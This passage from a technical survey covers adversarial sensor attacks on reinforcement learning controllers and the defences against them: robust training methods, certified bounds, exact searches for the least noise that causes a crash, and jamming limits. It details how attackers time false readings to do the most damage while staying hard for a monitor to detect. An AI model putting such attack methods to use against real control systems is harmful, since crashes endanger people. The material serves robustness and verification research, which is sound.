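Repeating this update from any initial guess converges to the correct V, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the scalar loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t), with a reward of −|x| and γ = 0.9, the solution is V(x) = −1.82|x| − 9.82ε. If the plant starts at x = 0, no attack can push the return below −9.82ε. The recursion closely resembles the one that RoVer-CoRe solves, but it uses a sum of rewards where RoVer-CoRe uses the smallest distance to failure.

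The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's action is the false reading, its reward is −r, and the policy is part of the environment. By standard theory, a best attack exists that needs neither randomness nor memory. This formulation also lets any reinforcement learning algorithm train an attacker by running the policy, without access to its weights.

Simpler attacks optimize over only the current step. The maximal action difference attack, for example, selects the reading that changes the action most. With the policy u = −2y, positive and negative errors of equal size change the action equally, so this attack has no basis for choosing between them. An attacker trained on long-run reward can learn that alternating the sign does far more damage than a constant error.

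### Why no policy may be best everywhere

Without an attacker, some deterministic, memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show that this fails under attack, using an example with three states in a ring. At each step, the policy either stays in its current state or moves to the next one. Moving earns 1 from state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and all other actions earn 0. A policy that moves from state 1 and stays elsewhere therefore earns 1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

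Suppose the attacker can report any of the three states. It reports state 2 when the system is in state 1, and state 1 when the system is in state 2 or 3. The policy that had a value of 100 now always takes the wrong action.

| Policy | Value under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
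| Choose at random, half and half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In states 2 and 3, the attacker can show a policy any reading, so the policy must stay regardless of the reading to earn 100 from both. But if it starts in state 1, such a policy never leaves and earns nothing. So no policy that uses only the current reading is best from all three states, and the random policy beats every deterministic one from state 1. In practice, training maximises an average over starting states, so policies can still be ranked. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and the random policy averages 50.

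### Training on perturbed readings

The first defences trained policies under attack, a method that had worked for image classifiers. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two early versions. One trained the policy on readings that made its worst action more likely. The other periodically added perturbed states to a DQN's stored experience.

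When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps of a PPO policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174. This was partly because the attack chose false readings by the wrong measure. PPO learns the value of each state (V) but not the value of each action in a state (Q), so the attack looked for readings that suggested a low-value state. But a false reading does harm only through the action it triggers in the true state, and a reading that suggests a low-value state may trigger a harmless action.

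Attack strength is also hard to choose, because the effects of false readings build up along a trajectory. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overly strong attacks can make the task unsolvable, leaving nothing to learn from, while weak ones produce little robustness. Naive training doesn't always ruin a policy, though. In a 2021 comparison, a Hopper policy trained in a similar way kept a reward of 2,755 without attack. Its reward under the strongest attack was 291, less than half an ordinary PPO policy's, but the same training helped on another robot, HalfCheetah.

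Training on random errors prepares a policy even less well for attacks. *Admissable* (2026) studies missing sensor readings rather than false ones. On Ant, the four-legged robot, a policy trained with randomly missing readings failed catastrophically when an adversary removed the most important reading. Training against an adversary gave better worst-case scores on all three robots tested, and the advantage grew with the number of readings.

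### Penalising changes in the action

Another approach leaves the training data alone and penalises the policy for responding to small errors. Its justification is a bound on how much reward an attack can take away. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in Zhang and colleagues' original version to give

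expected return lost ≤ [2R/(1 − γ)²] × D.

Here R is the largest absolute value of the reward at any step. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a false reading can shift the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits when it is not under attack.

As a guarantee, the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000R. Returns always lie between −100R and 100R, so no attack can take away more than 200R, and the bound adds information only if D is below 0.01. Its main use is to suggest what to penalise. For a PPO policy that adds random noise of standard deviation σ to an average action μ(y), the penalty at each visited state is

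max over |w| ≤ ε of (μ(x + w) − μ(x))² / (2σ²).

For a DQN, the penalty instead applies when some permitted reading could make another action overtake the preferred one.

Each training step has to estimate this maximum. Gradient search can do this, with some noise added because the gradient is zero at w = 0, but it may miss the worst error. CROWN-type bounds never underestimate the maximum, so lowering the bound also limits the true penalty. Both versions worked far better than naive training. In the 2020 tests on Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 state variables, the strongest of five attacks cut ordinary PPO's score from 5,271 to 884. With the gradient-search penalty, PPO scored 6,624 without attack and 6,074 under the strongest attack.

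The penalty's main weakness is that it doesn't account for what happens after the action. In the scalar plant, the less sensitive policy u = −0.2y had a larger worst deviation than u = −0.6y. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A small change in the action can be disastrous near the bomb but is harmless on the other route, so the policy needs to choose the safer route as well as respond smoothly.

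RADIAL, a 2021 method, partly accounts for consequences. It evaluates the usual training objective as if the attacker had made better-than-average actions as unlikely, and worse-than-average actions as likely, as the network's bounds allow. Andam and colleagues derive a bound on lost reward that contains both RADIAL's objective and the smoothness penalty, which helps explain why the two work better together. They also replace the penalty's fixed weight with one that increases during training when the policy misses a robustness target and decreases when the policy meets it.

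### Training against a learned attacker

If reinforcement learning can find the best attack on a policy, a designer can use that attack for training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, call their method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It repeats two phases:

1. Hold the policy fixed and train the attacker. A second network sees the true state and outputs an error, which the program clips to ε. The policy acts on the false reading, and the attacker receives the negative of the policy's reward.
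2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the policy on the false readings.

In the second phase, the policy faces a harder problem than an ordinary Markov decision process because the same reading can come from several true states. Earlier readings and actions help to tell these states apart, so memory is useful. In a small grid world, the attacker can report any cell next to the true one, which makes a memoryless policy that is optimal without attacks hit a trap repeatedly. Against the same attacker, a policy with eight internal memory states earned close to the perfect reward. However, that policy was computed for one fixed attack, and a new attacker could adapt to it.

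For larger tasks, the researchers used an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. Memory alone did not help much. On Ant, an LSTM policy scored −513 under the strongest attack with ordinary training, 716 with ATLA, and 3,765 with both ATLA and the smoothness penalty. This suggests that ATLA and the penalty fix different weaknesses.

ATLA needs roughly twice as many simulated steps because it also has to collect experience for training the attacker. The attacker has to learn an error for every observed variable, and Ant has 111. A later variant, PA-ATLA, trains the attacker to choose a harmful action, which has only eight components on Ant, and then uses gradients to find a false reading that pushes the policy towards that action. Liang and colleagues found that a PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, had learned to hop on one leg, which they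 took as a possible sign of overfitting to its attacker.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues' own method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), does not train an attacker. It first uses CROWN-type bounds to find the set A(x) of all actions that a false reading could trigger in state x. It then trains a second value network, the worst-attack critic, on the recursion

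Q(x, u) = r + γ × min over u′ in A(x′) of Q(x′, u′),

where x′ is the next state. The minimum assumes that the attacker will trigger the worst available action at every later step. Because the recursion needs only the transitions that ordinary training has already recorded, it requires no extra simulation.

WocaR trains the policy to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. It also weights the smoothness penalty by the gap between the best and worst action values in each state. In the video game Pong, this weight is largest when the ball is close to the paddle.

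Sound bounds can err only by making A(x) too large, and in that case the exact solution of the recursion is still a true lower bound on the reward under attack. The trained critic only approximates that solution, and for continuous actions it searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can miss the worst action. Its output is therefore an estimate that could be too high. In 2022, WocaR needed about half as many training steps as ATLA on three of four robots and scored better under most attacks.

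*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also avoids using a second network. Its method, Advis, reweights recorded trajectories. If a recorded action would be half as likely under the worst false reading, the trajectory counts half as much, and Advis multiplies these ratios across steps. The product soon becomes extreme. For example, a ratio of 0.9 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of 0.005, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. Advis therefore uses short windows of each trajectory and raises ε gradually during training. In the published experiments on simulated robots, it had better worst-case scores than the earlier methods.

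### Virtual Alternative Training

ATLA does not combine easily with off-policy algorithms such as SAC. ATLA's attacker learns from runs of one fixed policy, but SAC changes its policy constantly, so the attacker's data soon go out of date. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Virtual Alternative Training (VALT) that avoids this problem.

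VALT relies on the fact that the attacker gains exactly as much by showing reading y in state x as the policy loses by acting on y in that state. One value network can therefore be used for both the attacker and the policy, and the program can calculate a damaging reading from it without separate attacker runs.

The attacker in VALT chooses each permitted reading y with a probability proportional to exp(−V(x, y)/α), where V(x, y) is the value of acting on y when the true state is x. It therefore favors worse readings but does not always choose the worst one. If one reading leads to a value of 8 and another to 10, then with α = 1 it chooses the first 7.4 times as often. A large α makes the attack close to random noise, and a small α concentrates it on the worst reading. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS approximates a similar one by mixing random readings with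 the worst reading that a gradient search can find.

Nakanishi and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with ε of 0.075, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15 respectively. They ran eight kinds of attack against each policy, four of them learned, and averaged each score over 20 runs. Each pair of rewards in the table gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest average under any attack. The steps in the second column apply to all the SAC-based methods shown. The last column shows whichever PPO-based method had the best score under attack.

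| Task | Steps (millions) | SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | Best PPO-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 5,082 / 3,504 (ATLA, 10 million) |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 3,484 / 1,806 (ATLA, 10 million) |
| Walker2d | 1.5 | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 4,579 / 3,791 (WocaR, 2 million) |
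| Ant | 3 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 5,543 / 3,196 (smoothness penalty, 10 million) |

VALT succeeds most clearly on HalfCheetah, although plain SAC scores almost twice as high there without an attack. On Hopper, plain SAC is already robust and VALT adds little. The smoothness penalty alone does best on Walker2d. On Ant, a PPO policy with that penalty beats both versions of VALT but uses more than three times as many steps. Scores on Ant also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,297 for VALT-SOFT under its worst attack.

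The saving in simulated steps is more consistent. Nakanishi and colleagues also built a direct counterpart of ATLA, with a SAC policy and a PPO attacker. It needed 5 million more steps than VALT on three tasks and 10 million more on Ant, and it scored lower under attack than the better version of VALT on every task. VALT still needs more computation than plain SAC because it must compute the false readings. Excessive attack strength can also still be a problem. Training VALT-SOFT on Ant with only attacked readings made the policy too pessimistic to learn, and an even mix of true and false readings generally worked better.

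### What a score under attack proves

The worst-case reward is the policy's minimum reward over all permitted attacks. The lowest reward found in testing is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case reward, apart from sampling error, but a safety guarantee would need a lower bound.

A policy can score well against several attacks and still fail against attackers trained differently, as one did in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests. They trained a PPO policy for Walker2d with the smoothness penalty, and it scored 4,323 without an attack. Its scores stayed between 3,967 and 4,320 under random noise, three hand-designed attacks and two attackers trained with PPO. When the researchers trained the same two kinds of attacker with SAC instead, keeping the policy and the permitted errors the same, the scores fell to 293 and 281. The standard deviation for the score of 281 was 898, which would fit a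 robot that scored almost nothing in 19 runs and walked normally in one.

A policy can also look robust because nobody tuned an attacker's training settings for it. In their work on importance sampling, Andam and colleagues found that the settings that give the strongest attacker against one policy often give a weak one against another. They trained 2,328 attackers against each policy, whereas earlier studies used 30 to 200. The usual tests also miss other weaknesses. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that game-playing policies trained with the smoothness penalty or RADIAL were still vulnerable to perturbations designed without reference to the policy being attacked.

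### Training that makes verification easier

Two policies can score equally well under attack even when a verifier can prove much more about one than the other. Zhang and colleagues trained one DQN for Pong with a gradient-search penalty and another with a penalty based on CROWN-type bounds. Both kept a perfect score of 21 when an attacker changed each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. The verifier could not prove that any of the first network's actions were safe from change, but it proved that no permitted attack could change any of the second network's actions in the test games. Only the second penalty directly tightens the verifier's bounds, an approach Shi and colleagues later used for Lyapunov certificates.

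With bound-based training, the share of certified actions was also 100 percent in the game Freeway and 98.4 percent in BankHeist, but only 47.5 percent in RoadRunner. Even a few uncertified actions make it hard to guarantee the total reward, because n steps with m possible actions each produce up to m^n sequences to check. In a 1,000-step game with 98.4 percent of actions certified, 16 uncertain steps with two options each give up to 65,536 sequences. RoadRunner would have far too many to check. The Pong result also holds only for the starting conditions tested. CARRL uses similar bounds to choose actions while the system runs, rather than to train the network.

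When actions are continuous, almost any sensor error changes the action slightly, so the verifier can only prove a limit on the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that bound-based training made this limit a few times smaller on all five control tasks they tried. A smaller limit leads to smaller reachable sets. If the policy has no memory, a smaller limit also lets a stability proof that tolerates errors in the action cover larger sensor attacks. Such proofs still need equations for the plant, and for a walking robot these must include the impact of its feet on the ground.

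RADIAL and WocaR also use network bounds in training, so they should help a verifier in the same way. ATLA on its own has no term in its objective that tightens the bounds. An LSTM policy is harder to verify because its memory becomes part of the state. Bounds for LSTMs also take a lot of computation, so the 2021 ATLA experiments used a short gradient search for the smoothness penalty.

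## Attacks that strike only at chosen time steps

An adversary that alters every reading can do the most damage, but it gives a monitor the most chances to detect it. A few false readings can often do nearly as much damage. In the scalar loop with u = −0.6y, three consecutive false readings of full size reach 88 percent of the limit for an attack that never stops.

### When to act and what error to inject

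An intermittent attacker makes two choices: when to act and what error to inject. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote both into a single optimisation problem. In the notation here, the policy sees

y(t) = x(t) + b(t)w(t),

where b(t) is 1 if the attacker acts at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker looks for the b and w that reduce the total reward most while acting at no more than a fixed number of steps. An episode of L steps has 2^L possible patterns of b, and every false reading changes the states that follow, so solving the problem exactly is rarely practical. Most attacks instead pick the moments by a rule of thumb and then calculate an error for each one separately.

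The method for calculating the error comes from work on image classifiers. Schott and colleagues describe two versions. One finds the smallest error that changes the network's output, and the other finds the error within a fixed bound that changes the output most.

### Timing by preference and by predicted damage

The strategically timed attack, introduced by Lin and colleagues in 2017, alters a sensor reading only when the policy strongly prefers one action, meaning that the gap between the probabilities of its most and least likely actions exceeds a threshold. In the video game Pong, the gap is large when the paddle must move at once to meet the ball and small when the ball is far away. On average across five Atari games, the attack reduced the score as much as an attack on every step while altering only 25 percent of the readings.

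In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) choose which frames to attack by the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the policy is. Their attacker can query the policy but has no access to its weights. In the game Breakout, altering about 1 percent of frames defeated a DQN policy.

A strong preference is only a rough sign that the controller is vulnerable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found this with a simulated racing car in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy's preference was strongest on a straight stretch of road, where good steering earned the most reward, so the strategically timed attack struck there. But the car was more vulnerable near a corner, where it was less stable.

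The critical point attack chooses when to strike by forecasting the effect of a wrong action, rather than by using the controller's preference among actions. A model trained on recorded runs predicts where the system will be a few steps later, both with and without a given wrong action. The attacker acts only if the two predictions differ by more than a threshold on a task-specific measure of danger, which for the car was the distance from the centre of the road. A single false reading usually made the car crash or lose control, while the strategically timed attack needed about 80 of the 400 steps to do equal damage. The critical point attack needed two false readings in each of Pong and Breakout, while the strategically timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

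A second method in the same paper trains an adversary to choose when to attack and which wrong action to cause, so it needs no hand-written measure of danger. It needed one to five false readings to sharply reduce the rewards of four simulated robots.

The forecasts for the racing car identified the critical moments with 81.5 percent accuracy, so a better model might succeed where this one fails.

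### An exact search for the least noise

Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, calculate the smallest sensor error that can drive a system from a given starting state to failure. They measure an attack by its peak noise, the largest error at any one step. The attacker may act at every step or only at some.

An exact answer is possible because the policies under study choose from a short list of actions. The attacker can inject infinitely many different errors, but an error affects the plant only through the action the policy then chooses. If there are m actions and the plant is deterministic, at most m^T trajectories of T steps can follow from one starting state.

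The search arranges these trajectories as a tree, in which each node is a plant state and each branch is an action. Each branch's weight is the smallest error that would make the policy choose that action in that state. The weight is zero for the action the policy would choose without any error.

For each other action, the program uses binary search to find the smallest change in the sensor reading that would trigger it. At each step, a neural network verifier checks whether any reading within a distance δ of the true one triggers the action. If the verifier finds such a reading, the program tries a smaller δ, and if the verifier proves that none exists, the program tries a larger one. Finding the smallest change to within 0.01 percent of the sensor's range takes 14 queries when the search interval starts as the full range. A simulator then applies the action to the true state to produce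 the next node. Each node is a single state, so the wrapping effect does not arise. The simulator can be a black box, so the program doesn't need the plant's equations.

The program keeps a list of the branches it has not yet followed and always picks the one that requires the least effort from the attacker. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state.

For example, a vehicle starts 4 metres from a wall, and its policy reads the distance. The vehicle moves 3 metres towards the wall if the reading is at least 6.5 metres, moves 1 metre if the reading is at least 2.4 but below 6.5, and otherwise stays still. With correct readings, it moves to 3 metres from the wall, then to 2 metres, and stops. The table gives the sensor error, in metres, needed to cause each action.

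| True distance | Stay | Move 1 metre | Move 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

With a limit of four steps, the search first follows the branches that require no noise, which leave the vehicle waiting 2 metres from the wall. It then follows the branches that require 0.4 metres of noise, which bring the vehicle to 1 metre from the wall, and the branch that requires 0.6 metres, which only delays the vehicle. Of the remaining branches, the one that requires the least noise takes the vehicle from 1 metre into the wall with 1.4 metres of noise. The smallest peak noise that causes a crash is therefore 1.4 metres, and the attack consists of two false readings, with errors of 0.4 and 1.4 metres.

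A proof by contradiction shows that the first unsafe path the search finds has the least peak noise. Suppose the search returns a path with peak noise M, but another path to failure needs only errors smaller than M. When the search followed the branch that requires noise M, it had not yet reached the end of the other path, or it would have stopped there. The next branch on that other path was therefore already on the list and required noise below M. The search would have followed that branch first, so the other path cannot exist.

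For the same reason, the search can stop early and still give a valid lower bound. When it follows a branch that requires an error of M, every other branch on the list requires an error of at least M. Any unexplored route to failure must use one of these branches, so it must include an error of at least M. In the vehicle example, a search that stops after following the branch that requires an error of 0.6 metres has proved that smaller errors cannot cause a crash within four steps. These guarantees hold for every choice of timing, so within the step limit they cover persistent attacks as well as intermittent ones.

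The search can also start from a failure and work backwards, adding the states and actions that could have led there, until it reaches a safe state. Krish and colleagues do this for aircraft because there are far fewer collision states than starting states. The backward search needs no step limit, but it requires a plant model that can run in reverse.

### Results on four systems

The collision-avoidance policy is a neural network that imitates the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five turn advisories, and failure means coming within 500 feet of the other aircraft. In the formation task, a wingman must keep its position near a lead aircraft without coming within 150 feet of it. The other two tasks are cart-pole and a simulated lunar lander. The table gives the lowest peak noise found over all the starting or collision states tried, as a percentage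 of each sensor's range.

| System | Actions | Least peak noise | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5 | 0.63% | 385 feet in distance, 2.3 degrees in each angle |
| Formation flying | 16 | 7.2% | 72 feet in position |
| Cart-pole | 2 | 1.6% | 0.8 degrees in the pole's angle |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 0.1% | 0.01 units in height |

The failures from deviations below 1 percent described in the paper's abstract occurred in the collision-avoidance system and the lunar lander, but not in the other two systems. Percentages of a range are also hard to compare across systems, since the same physical error is a smaller percentage of a wider range.

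For collision avoidance, the researchers repeated the search with some sensors protected from attack. When the attacker could falsify only the bearing to the other aircraft, the least peak noise rose from 0.63 to 1.38 percent (5 degrees). It was 2.25 percent when the attacker could falsify only the other aircraft's heading, and more than 10 percent when the attacker could falsify only the distance. A designer who could protect only one sensor should therefore choose the bearing sensor, because protecting it raises the least peak noise to 2.14 percent. Protecting the distance sensor instead would raise it only to about 0.84 percent.

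Krish and colleagues also used the exact result to judge three existing attacks on cart-pole. They ran 50 trials in which they already knew from the search that 1.6 percent noise was enough to cause a failure.

| Method | Lowest noise with any success | Noise needed to succeed in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned adversary | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical point attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
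| Strategically timed attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The learned adversary, of the kind used in ATLA, came very close to the true minimum noise. But between 1.65 and 2.5 percent noise, it failed in some trials even though a successful attack existed in all of them. A designer who relied on it at 2 percent would have judged some vulnerable cases safe. The critical point and strategically timed attacks needed at least eight times the minimum noise, partly because they were designed to alter few readings rather than to keep each error as small as possible.

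### Small errors or few errors

In all four systems, even the attacks that used the least noise had to alter more than one reading to produce an unsafe trajectory. Most unsafe trajectories needed noise at more than 75 percent of their steps in collision avoidance and formation flying, but at fewer than half in cart-pole and the lunar lander.

The racing car, by contrast, usually crashed or lost control after one attacked step. The two results are not directly comparable, because the systems differ and the methods minimise different quantities. Sun and colleagues minimised the number of attacked steps and allowed whatever error was needed to trigger the wrong action. The tree search minimises peak noise, regardless of the number of attacked steps or the total error, so it favours ten small errors over one slightly larger one.

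The vehicle example has the same trade-off. One false reading can cause a crash if the error can reach 3.5 metres, because the vehicle then moves 3 metres when it is only 3 metres from the wall. If errors must stay below 3.5 metres, the attacker needs at least two false readings, and if they must stay below 1.4 metres, no number of false readings can cause a crash. So although the published results include no single-step failures, they do not show that the four systems can survive one large error.

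With a small change, the search could find the fewest attacked steps that lead to failure for a fixed ε. The program would discard every branch that requires a sensor change larger than ε, then count each remaining branch that requires any change as one attacked step. Krish and colleagues did not run this version, but their cart-pole attacks altered as few as six readings, compared with about eight for the critical point and strategically timed attacks. The learned adversary attacked all 15 steps.

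The most damaging moment also varied by task. The largest error tended to come near the end of the trajectory in collision avoidance and cart-pole, but often came at the start in formation flying and the lunar lander. A monitor that checks most closely when the system is already near danger could therefore miss the most damaging false reading.

### Limits of the exact search

**Discrete actions.** If an action can take any value in a range, each node in the tree has infinitely many branches. The formation task originally had continuous controls, so the researchers trained a separate policy with four rudder settings and four throttle settings. When they fed the false readings from their attacks on this policy to the original continuous controller, the two aircraft came close to the collision distance but never crossed it. This shows that neither the attacks nor the guarantees automatically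 carry over from a discretised policy to the original. It doesn't show that the continuous controller is safer, because the attacks had been calculated for a different network.

Cart-pole has 32,768 possible action sequences over 15 steps, and the formation task passes a million after five. Searching the branches that need the least noise first avoids many of these sequences, but the researchers still limited the cart-pole search to 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at the usual rate of 50 steps per second. A longer attack might need less noise. In the vehicle example, an attacker needs a peak noise of at least 2.5 metres with three steps, but only 1.4 metres with four. An attack that slowly builds up a resonance, like the one Wang and colleagues designed for a different cart-pole policy, would not fit into 15 steps.

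Each search covers one starting state, or one final state if it runs backwards, and nearby states can give very different answers. For example, when the vehicle's starting distance from the wall increases from 4 to 4.1 metres, the smallest peak noise the attacker needs over four steps rises from 1.4 to 2.4 metres. The extra 10 centimetres leave the vehicle just short of the wall, so the attacker has to trigger one more move.

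Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to look for the state in which the least noise causes a failure. This method chooses each state to test using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results. For collision avoidance, it needed about 110 searches to get close to the lowest noise level found, 0.63 percent, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. But it did not reliably reach that level, because the noise needed changed abruptly between neighbouring states, and it settled on a state that needed 0.65 percent. Neither method can prove that no untested state needs less. The least noise that can cause a collision is therefore at most 0.63 percent, and the guarantee against smaller errors applies only to the states searched.

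As with the other methods, the guarantee carries over to the real plant only if the simulator matches it.

### Other certified searches and bounds

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, had already used a tree that grows in order of error size, but to bound the total reward. Their method first smooths the policy by averaging the value of each action over many noisy copies of the reading. The averaged values change only gradually with the reading, which gives a distance r within which no false reading can change the chosen action:

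r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, q₁ and q₂ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For example, if q₁ = 0.84 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.5σ. Replacing q₂ with the value of the third-best action gives the distance at which that action might also become possible.

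The search starts with no error and raises ε to the next value at which some new action becomes possible. It then explores every new trajectory and records the lowest reward. This gives a lower bound on the reward for each range of ε. In the game Freeway, these bounds matched the reward under an actual attack over a wide range of ε, so no higher bound is possible there. In Pong, the method gave useful bounds only for small errors and light smoothing.

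The distances in *CROP* are safe underestimates, so its search can follow branches that no permitted error would trigger, which makes its bound lower than necessary. The verifier in the 2024 search finds the actual threshold to within a small tolerance. *CROP*'s guarantee applies to the smoothed policy instead of the original network, and it holds with a chosen statistical confidence because the averages come from samples. Both searches require discrete actions and a plant without randomness.

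Newer certificates have wider coverage but do not compute the exact minimum. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* bounds the reward of a smoothed policy over every permitted sequence of errors, using a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) gives the attacker one budget for the whole episode, which limits the square root of the sum of squared errors. With a budget of 1, the attacker can inject one error of size 1 or a hundred errors of size 0.1. Both papers certify reward, so their bounds do not identify the smallest error that causes a crash.

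*Closing the Loop* starts from a whole set of initial states, which removes one restriction of the tree search, but it does not look for the smallest harmful perturbation. If its perturbations enter through the observation, repeating the check with perturbation sets of different sizes could give a lower bound on the smallest peak noise that causes failure. Simulated failures would give an upper bound.

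Most practical tools still check one action at a time. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) compare verifiers only for errors in a single reading, using the same four kinds of task as the 2024 search: aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying, cart-pole and the lunar lander. They found that tools based on bounds, such as α,β-CROWN, handled large numbers of these checks faster than exact solvers. They report that verification of whole trajectories has no standard benchmarks and that computing time is the main obstacle. A faster verifier would extend the tree search's horizon only a little. If the search had to follow every branch, a tenfold speedup would add about three steps for cart-pole and less than one for formation flying.

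## Guarantees for attackers with a limited budget

Proofs can extend much further than the exact search for the least noise if there is a limit on how often the attacker acts or how much error they can add in total. Control theorists have mostly studied limits on timing, with jammed channels and overloaded computers in mind. Limits on total error come from machine learning and lead to guarantees about reward.

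### At most m bad steps in any K

A weakly-hard rule allows at most m bad steps among any K consecutive ones. Engineers use it for control programs that occasionally miss a deadline, but it describes an intermittent attacker equally well. In the scalar loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6w(t), suppose that the attacker can falsify at most one reading in any four, by at most ε. Before each new false reading has its effect, the effect of the last one has shrunk to 0.5^4, or 1/16, of its size. The largest deviation therefore approaches

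0.6ε(1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …) = 0.64ε,

compared with 1.2ε for a persistent attack.

The length of the window matters as well as the proportion of falsified readings. An attacker who falsifies every second reading reaches 0.8ε, as shown earlier. A limit of two readings in any four allows the same proportion, but the attacker can now falsify two in a row and reach 0.96ε. If the rule limits only the long-run proportion to one half, the attacker can leave many readings untouched, then falsify a long run of them and get as close to 1.2ε as they like.

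When the actuator is weak, a limit on how often readings are false can replace a limit on how large the errors are. Suppose that the action cannot exceed 0.3 and that the attacker can report any number. A persistent attacker can then make the state grow without limit, following x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.3. If at most one reading in any four consecutive readings is false, three clean steps divide the deviation by eight before the next push. The deviation of a plant that starts at rest then never exceeds the solution of r = 1.1(r/8) + 0.3, which is about 0.35, whatever the false readings are.

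### How many readings can a loop lose?

With zero action at each jammed step, one good reading in the scalar loop more than undoes seven lost ones. When a fraction p of the readings is lost, the state therefore shrinks in the long run if

p ln 1.1 < (1 − p) ln 2, or p < 0.693/(0.693 + 0.095) = 0.88.

The plant can thus lose almost 88 percent of its readings and still converge, but its state can become very large along the way. If 100 readings in a row are lost, the state grows almost 14,000-fold before the next 14 good readings bring it down to 84 percent of its starting value. Keeping the state within a safety limit therefore requires a cap on the length of each outage as well as on the total.

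De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, prove a result of this kind for linear plants in continuous time. They keep their earlier limit on total jamming time, now written as κ + L/T over every interval of length L, and add a limit of η + L/τ_D on the number of separate outages. Like κ, the constant η allows for bursts, 1/T is the long-run share of time jammed, and τ_D is the average time between the starts of outages. The loop is input-to-state stable if

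Δ/τ_D + 1/T < ω₁/(ω₁ + ω₂),

where ω₁ is the rate at which a Lyapunov function V falls while messages get through and ω₂ is a bound on how fast it can rise while they do not. The right-hand side has the same form as the 88 percent limit, with ln 2 as the rate of decay and ln 1.1 as the rate of growth.

The other new term, Δ/τ_D, accounts for the delay after each outage. The controller sends messages at discrete times, so when the jamming stops, the plant keeps running on an old action until the next attempt, at most Δ later. Without a limit on frequency, an attacker could block every message with very short pulses that use little jamming time. De Persis and Tesi therefore let the controller retry more often during an outage, which reduces Δ.

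The number of outages matters even without this delay, because the plant holds the last action it received. In the scalar loop, suppose that one good reading arrives and the next three are lost. The held action pushes the state past the target to 1.32 times its original distance on the other side, so the state grows even though only 75 percent of the readings are lost. With eight good readings followed by 32 lost ones, 80 percent are lost, yet the state shrinks to 0.86 of its original distance over each cycle. Frequent short outages do more harm here than rare long ones, because each outage leaves the plant with another outdated action.

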